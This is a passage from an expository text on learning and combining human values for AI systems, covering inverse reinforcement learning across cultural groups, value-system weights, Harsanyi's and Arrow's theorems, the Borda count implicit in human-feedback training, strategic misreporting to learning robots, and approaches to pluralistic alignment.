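Differences in what people know and which options they have can mislead a program in the same way. A driver who never takes the scenic road may not know it exists, or may drive a lorry too heavy for the road's bridge. Grouping people by behaviour before inferring their rewards doesn't help here, because it can separate Farah from George and group George with a rich person who enjoys slow roads.

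Kim and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that everyone shares one true reward function. They attribute differences between demonstrators to limited skill, limited resources or corrupted data, and their method uses declared limits on how badly each demonstrator performs. The assumption is reasonable for arithmetic, where people agree on what a right answer is. In the town, it would mean treating at least one group of drivers as incompetent. A program could fit the same data under either assumption, and the choice between them is another normative assumption.

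### An experiment with two cultural groups

The University of Washington (2025) announced an experiment on whether a machine could learn a culture's values by watching its members. The researchers reasoned that because values differ between cultures, a system trained on the whole internet won't suit everyone equally well. For *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivist on average, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to share more.

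The participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks in separate kitchens make onion soup. Each soup earns its cook 10 points. The cook on the left has a short walk to the onions, and the cook on the right has a long one. The left-hand cook can put an onion on a bridge between the kitchens for the other to use, but this takes time away from making soup. Participants played three one-minute rounds with a computer program as their partner, but weren't told it was a program. They had the left-hand kitchen in the first and third rounds and the right-hand kitchen in the second.

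In the first round, Latino participants shared on average 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The variation within each group was larger than this gap, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. In an earlier version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) reported that gender, age, race and politics together explained 8 per cent of the variation in sharing, so a machine could not accurately predict a player's generosity from those four facts alone.

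Oliveira and colleagues then applied maximum entropy IRL, with a neural network for the reward function, to the first round. They cut the play into 2,958 short sequences, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down. In 476 of them, the player gave the onion away. The researchers described each situation with eighteen numbers, such as the cook's position and whether there was an onion on the bridge. They trained a separate reward function on each cultural group's sequences and, for comparison, one on the sequences in which a player gave the onion away and one on the rest.

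In the reward function learned from Latino players, an onion in the other cook's hands was worth 27% as much as one in the player's own pot, compared with 8% in the function learned from White players. In the original kitchen and six new layouts, the function learned from Latino players always gave sharing a higher reward relative to cooking than the other function did.

The researchers also transferred the two numbers to a new problem. A program with a regular income had to decide at each step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer program, and both had unpredictable expenses. The program with the Latino players' rewards donated more often. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because the researchers chose to treat onions as money and gave that program the larger reward for the other program having money. They didn't test whether Latino people would donate more in this game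 than White people, and they acknowledge that one game may not capture a culture's values. They cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

It is also unclear how much of the gap in the first round reflects values. In the second round, the researchers randomly chose half the participants to receive onions from their partner. Those participants shared about twice as much in the third round as they had in the first, while the others hardly changed. The difference between the cultural groups was no longer statistically significant. A minute of being helped made at least as much difference as cultural background, so a program trained on the third round might have inferred different values from the same people.

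The groups also differed in their share of women, who made up 78 per cent of the White participants and 52 per cent of the Latino ones. The 2023 version reports that men shared more and that the gender effect was twice as large as the cultural one. The cultural gap remained when the researchers controlled for gender, but the program learned from each group without that adjustment, so its reward functions may partly reflect the mix of men and women. The measure of sharing also depends on skill. Someone who gives away one onion and delivers two soups scores 0.5, while a faster cook who gives away one and delivers four scores 0.25.

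Participants gave up very little by sharing, because they received a flat $2 whatever their score. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the gap might have been different with money at stake. They also warn that a program that learns from a group could pick up the group's prejudices, and that someone could use such a program to imitate a person's culture and win that person's trust.

The experiment shows that IRL can infer a difference in reward from an average difference in behaviour, and that the inferred difference carries over to new kitchens. But each group's reward function describes an average player, as the pooled estimate did in the town with two roads, and many players in each group were very different from that average.

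### What a value means and how much it matters

Two people can disagree about a choice because they understand a value differently or because they give it different weight. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two. They start from a list of values that someone has already drawn up and give each value v its own reward function, R_v, which everyone shares. This is the value's *grounding*, and it specifies what counts as sustainable or efficient, for example. Each person j then has a set of weights, their *value system*:

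R_j(s,a) = Σ_v w_jv × R_v(s,a)

In one example, a route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. Someone who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability values the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4. They take the motorway, even though it is less efficient and efficiency matters more to them. The weights also depend on the units, so measuring time in minutes instead of hours would change them without changing anyone's values.

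The program learns in two stages. First, experts compare pairs of routes on one value at a time and state how much better one is than the other. They give a degree rather than a yes or no because the program needs a measure of how strongly each route serves each value before it can trade the values off. Then the program uses maximum entropy IRL to infer each person's weights from their choices. This leaves only a few numbers to learn about each person, which helps because data on each individual is scarce.

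Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated people in two settings. In the first, firefighters balanced good professional practice against saving as many lives as possible at any risk. The program recovered the weights they gave these values to within 0.002. In the second, drivers on part of Shanghai's road network balanced sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program reproduced their routes perfectly but got some of the weights wrong.

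| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Inferred weights | Preferences between random routes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |

This happens because roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights lead to the same routes. The driver in the first row doesn't care about sustainability, but the program gives it a weight of 0.15. This error would start to matter if electric cars broke the link between time and fuel, because the program might then send that driver on a slower route to save energy.

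These were favourable conditions. The simulated people cared only about the listed values, except when two options tied. The researchers computed the experts' comparisons from the true reward functions and gave the program each person's exact policy instead of a limited sample of choices. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method on real people making sequences of decisions.

The method also requires everyone to mean the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect that this won't be true in multicultural societies. They give the example of fairness, which can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of work. Suppose two flatmates care equally about fairness, but one thinks it means splitting the chores evenly and the other thinks it means returning favours. If the second flatmate skips the washing-up for someone who never cooks, a program that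 has learned the first meaning will infer that the second flatmate cares less about fairness.

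## Can conflicting values be combined?

Hugo and Iris share an office with room for one drinks machine, and a robot has to choose between a coffee machine and a tea machine. The robot has seen Hugo pick coffee over tea 73 per cent of the time and Iris pick tea over coffee 82 per cent of the time. It could add up their rewards for each machine and order the one with the higher total, but the totals depend on how strong Hugo's preference is compared with Iris's, and their choices don't reveal that.

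| Assumed consistency | Hugo's preference for coffee | Iris's preference for tea | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 for both | 1 | 1.5 | Tea |
| β = 0.5 for Hugo, 1 for Iris | 2 | 1.5 | Coffee |

As with Carl, doubling Hugo's rewards and halving his β leaves his behaviour exactly as it was, but here it reverses the robot's decision. (Adding a constant to all his rewards still does no harm, because it raises both totals equally.)

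### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The best-known argument for adding people's rewards at all comes from John Harsanyi, the economist who wanted to exclude malicious preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the theorem he published in 1955. It assumes that the machine and all the people rank gambles by expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and that they agree on the probabilities. It adds one moral condition, which is that the machine must prefer x to y whenever every person does. The machine's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

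U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Multiplying the utilities, for example, would break the moral condition. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 to each person and the wrong one 0, and a combined machine that makes both drinks badly is worth 0.49 to each. Tossing a coin between a coffee machine and a tea machine gives each person an expected 0.5, so both prefer the toss. A robot that multiplied their utilities would value the toss at 0, because one person always gets nothing. It would value the combined machine at 0.24 and so choose it against both people's preference. Adding the utilities gives 1 for the toss and 0.98 for the combined machine, so a robot that added them would choose the toss.

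The assumption that people share the same probabilities also matters. Suppose a supplier offers a surprise machine, which Hugo is 90 per cent sure makes coffee and Iris is 90 per cent sure makes tea. Both would rather have it than a juice machine worth 0.6 to each, but only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the odds. The surprise machine is worth 1 in total whichever drink it makes, while the juice machine is worth 1.2.

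Adding also ignores how evenly people share the benefits. It gives the coffee machine a total of 1, the same as the coin toss, although the toss gives Iris a chance. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Both average 2, so adding ranks them equally. Multiplying would favour the first answer, but it would sometimes choose against what everybody prefers.

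Harsanyi's theorem doesn't fix the weights, so it doesn't settle which machine to order. He argued separately for equal weights by imagining someone who must choose for the group without knowing which member they will turn out to be. That person would give each position the same probability, and so maximise the unweighted sum. But equal weights are meaningful only if Hugo's and Iris's preferences are measured in the same units, so the person choosing would already have to know whether Hugo enjoys coffee more than Iris enjoys tea.

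### Putting people on one scale

There are several ways to make the units match, and each one favours somebody.

| Rule for the scale | Who gains influence |
|---|---|
| Everyone has the same β | People who choose consistently |
| Everyone's best option is worth 1 and their worst 0 | People with little at stake |
| Everyone's rewards for all the options add up to 1 | People who like only one thing |
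| A reward is worth what the person would pay for it | People with money |

The first rule would get Iris her tea machine. But if Hugo wavers because he is often distracted, he would lose influence for a reason unrelated to how much he likes coffee. Under the second rule, a colleague who slightly prefers nuts in a shared lunch counts as much as one with a dangerous allergy, and two such colleagues would outvote her. Under the third, someone who likes tea and juice equally can give each only half the weight that a coffee lover gives to coffee. The fourth would repeat the mistake about the toll road, where Farah and George valued the 20 minutes equally, but she would have paid up to £20 for them and he less than £3.

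Some comparisons between people are still easy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who finds a mask inconvenient and someone else who will fall severely ill without that precaution. Nearly everyone would prioritize preventing the illness. But that judgement is a normative assumption that the two people's choices alone don't support. Economists have had trouble even discussing such judgements. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) attributes this to Paul Samuelson's insistence on observable choice, which left the profession without a widely accepted language for describing how intense preferences are or how they compare.

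### Counting votes instead

Voting avoids the comparison by using only the order in which each person ranks the options. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Three respectable voting methods each give a different result for these rankings.

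| Method | How it works here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second give C 25, B 24 and A 20 | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out, then A beats B by 12 to 11 | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Majorities prefer A to B (12–11), B to C (13–10) and C to A (15–8), so the narrowest is ignored | B, C, A |

Each voter here has consistent preferences, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting when there are at least three options. He considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings into a complete, consistent group ranking, and he added two conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too, and the group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two. The only such methods are dictatorships, in which the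 group always shares one particular person's strict preferences.

Conitzer and colleagues (who include Russell) explain that the usual way to avoid Arrow's result is to relax the last condition, as the Borda count does. In the example, it puts C ahead of B, but if A were no longer available, B would beat C by 13 to 10. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to Harsanyi's sum, because the sum uses how strongly people prefer things as well as the order in which they rank them. Without a common scale, the information about strength isn't available.

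### The vote hidden in human feedback

Companies that train language models on comparisons from many people are already using a voting rule to combine those people's preferences, though they usually don't describe it that way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting one reward function to everyone's comparisons ranks the answers by Borda count.

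The proof is short. When the reward function fits the data as well as possible, it predicts that each answer will win exactly as many comparisons as that answer really won. (Maximum entropy IRL matches feature counts in the same way.) An answer's predicted wins rise with its reward, so answers with more wins get higher rewards. The average share of comparisons an answer wins is its Borda count, up to a change of scale. If the 23 voters compared every pair of answers, the fitted rewards would be about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A. The reward function would then predict that 51 per cent of people prefer C to B, when only 43 per cent do.

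The result holds exactly when there is unlimited data and the program can give every answer its own reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, if the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features instead, the program may rank one answer below another even though everyone prefers the first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the hidden vote with a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that including this information is worth −1 to 80 per cent of users and 10 to the other 20 per cent. The average benefit of including it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, leaving it out wins 80 per cent of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it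 out. Giving strong preferences more weight would help here, though Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The Borda count has the advantage of favouring answers that most people find acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves and the rest can't stand. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that this rewards blandness. Near-duplicates are a more awkward problem for language models. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of B to the election above, and every voter ranks it just below B. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, B now scores 47 and C only 35, so B wins instead of C. Language models produce paraphrases all the time, and the number they produce isn't evidence of what people want. One proposed fix gives less weight to answers that have close neighbours, but then someone has to decide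 which answers count as close.

No way of counting people's choices can fully make up for not knowing how strong their preferences are. Halpern and colleagues assume that people share the same β, that all rewards run from 0 to 1, and that each person makes one comparison. They report that when β is large, any method's average reward can, in the worst case, be about β/2 times smaller than the best available, which is roughly a tenfold loss at β = 20. The loss grows with β because more consistent people choose the same way whether they care a little or a lot. For the Borda count, the worst case is at least about twice as bad.

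A *maximal lottery* does reach the β/2 limit. It picks answers at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative would beat it on average. For the 23 voters, it picks A 27 per cent of the time, B 64 per cent and C 9 per cent. Halpern and colleagues explain that Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery by having it compete against other versions of itself. Choosing at random seems reasonable for suggesting a poem, but less so for medical questions, because the same question could get different answers.

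Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to make the disagreement visible with a program that learns a range of rewards for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which was which. An ordinary reward function scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One version of the new program did so for 13 per cent when it scored each answer by the bottom of its range, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. Without this cautious scoring, the same version did worse than the ordinary function, at 32 per cent, so detecting the disagreement helped only because the researchers had also decided how to act on it.

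### When people know the machine is watching

The nine voters who rank the options BCA lose narrowly under the Borda count. If two of them pretend to prefer A to C, C drops to 23 points and B wins with 24. If all nine do this, A, their last choice, wins with 29.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting method involves no chance, can produce at least three different winners and has no dictator, somebody will sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. Some narrower problems avoid this. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people who rate an answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Two give it 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3. By reporting 0, the third can pull the average down from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. If people only want the result to be close to their own rating, nobody can gain by misreporting when the median is used. But the median also stays at 6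 if the third person really thinks the answer is a catastrophe, so it can ignore a strong objection.

People face the same temptation when a robot infers their preferences from what they do instead of from a ballot. If the office robot assumes that everyone has the same β, it interprets consistent choices as strong preferences. Hugo could then get a coffee machine for years by drinking coffee at every break for a fortnight, even when he wanted tea.

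*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) analyses how people behave when a robot learns from several of them at once. A person teaching the robot alone has every reason to teach honestly. With several people, the robot maximises some combination of their rewards, while each person cares only about their own. The paper applies Gibbard's theorem to the case in which demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards. Unless one person decides the outcome or the robot has only two possible courses of action, at least one person's best way to behave can depend on what the others do. If the robot may choose at random, the only further exceptions are mixtures of similarly restricted methods.

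One experiment tested whether a person could gain by misleading maximum entropy IRL. Two simulated people each showed a robot one path through a small grid, and the robot fitted a single reward function to both paths. When the first person wanted something the second also liked, the second did best by being honest. When their wishes had nothing in common, the second person did better by taking a path that was worse for them at the time but moved the robot's estimate closer to what they wanted.

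People have more reason to be honest if misleading the robot means giving up something they want. In another of their models, people take turns choosing among options and receive what they choose, and then the robot chooses once. If a person values their favourite option at 0.5 and their next choice at 0.4, each false choice loses them at least 0.1. Influencing the robot can gain them at most 0.5, so they never benefit from making more than five false choices. Over 50 turns, at least 90 per cent of their choices will therefore be honest. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a second paper with the same main title, reach a similar conclusion for people who earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. A household robot that watches for a week and then serves for ten years is close to the opposite case, because most of the rewards would come from the robot's actions.

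Honest behaviour isn't enough either. If people always pick their favourite, the robot learns what each person likes best but not by how much, and Fickinger and colleagues prove that its losses can then keep growing for as long as it acts. If the robot served only one person, knowing that person's favourite would be enough.

A group of people has already manipulated a learning system. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), Hadfield-Menell recalled Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from messages on Twitter. Users of the website 4chan noticed how easily it could be influenced and organised a successful campaign to radicalise it.

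### Values that may share no scale

So far the difficulty has been finding the right weights for conflicting values. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some conflicts have no right weights, because values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) uses this argument against every attempt to write human values as a single utility function. Such a function assigns each outcome a number, so it must rank one of any two outcomes higher or rank them equal. A content moderator has to weigh free expression against safety, accuracy and respect for different cultures. If Berlin is right, no amount of data about moderators would reveal the correct weights.

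The problem can arise within one person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. That person may prefer neither option and still not regard the two as equal. If the options were equally good, an extra £100 a year in one country would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

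Boltzmann rationality cannot represent such gaps. If many people in this position split evenly between the options, a program using this model would infer that they were indifferent, and a robot acting on that inference might send them wherever the plane ticket was cheaper. The method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, which gives each person a set of weights, also assumes that there is always some exchange rate between values.

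The standard reply is that decisions impose trade-offs anyway. A moderator who removes one post and leaves up another has weighed free expression against other values, whether or not they believe it can be weighed. Spizzirri accepts part of this. A machine can keep several values separate and discard only the options that are worse than another in some respect and better in none. But to choose one of the remaining options, it must apply weights, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking every time is impractical for a system that makes millions of decisions.

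This reply seems right about action, since doing nothing also has consequences, but it gives less support to IRL. A machine's decisions will imply weights, but people may not have had those weights beforehand for the machine to discover. Where they didn't, the machine or its designers are choosing the weights themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from this that a good assistant should help the would-be emigrant understand the choice and not pretend to know which country is better. That works when one person is deciding for themselves, but a moderator has to decide for everybody.

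### One compromise, several systems or agreed rules

Training a single model on everyone's feedback produces one compromise, and further training can turn a slight majority into near-unanimity. Take the town from the last section, where the pooled preference for the fast road was 0.36. A model that starts out recommending both roads equally and then trains hard enough to multiply that preference by 10 will recommend the fast road 97 per cent of the time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, report early evidence that standard training does make models less representative of the range of human opinion. They describe three ways for one model to do better:

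- **Overton pluralism** means giving all the reasonable answers to a question. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice gives fringe views equal standing with well-supported ones.
- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from whatever perspective the user asks for. Designers still have to decide which perspectives to allow, and the model may reduce a group to a stereotype.
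- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as some population would. This suits simulated surveys, but it also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

Researchers have made progress on all of these. An earlier system produced Overton answers by combining a main model with several models of particular communities and another that summarised their responses. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to offer the different perspectives. For the distributional kind, Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 method that fits a small set of reward functions that together reproduce the share of people who prefer each answer. In the town, it could represent both groups of drivers.

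Steering is hard to verify. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well language models followed the decision policies of different organisations. In one area, models were about equally accurate in their final decisions, even though their decision processes matched the policy to very different degrees. An organisation that checked only the decisions could therefore adopt a model that applied values other than its own, and not discover this until an unfamiliar case came up.

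A second approach is to build several systems. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for the evening. Each country might train a system on its own citizens' feedback, or people might form groups after giving their feedback. This avoids forcing a compromise on anyone, but it may divide people needlessly, and systems with different goals may come into conflict. It also doesn't help with decisions everyone has to share, such as where a town builds a road. At the extreme, each person would have their own system. Halpern and colleagues warn that this could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

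Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer a third approach, in which people negotiate rules for each kind of system instead of combining their preferences. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would serve its user without harming others. People who would never agree on a ranking of all possible outcomes can often agree on rules like these. Rules can also protect a minority from a majority. If most users would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted stories, adding up everyone's preferences would favour allowing it, but an agreed rule could let the copyright holders veto it.

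Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest two options for when negotiations fail. Where a system hardly affects anyone but its user, people can use different systems. Elsewhere, a machine could follow the rules that people would have agreed to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes approximating such an agreement with less computation, since a machine can't simulate a full negotiation before every decision. But predicting what people would accept is another inference that depends on a behavioural model. People with more power may also get better terms, unless the machine assumes a fair starting point that never existed.

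Agreeing on rules doesn't remove the trade-offs either. Spizzirri points out that an instruction to be helpful and harmless states the conflict between the two without resolving it. People who negotiate such rules must also agree on which goal takes priority when they conflict, or on who will decide.
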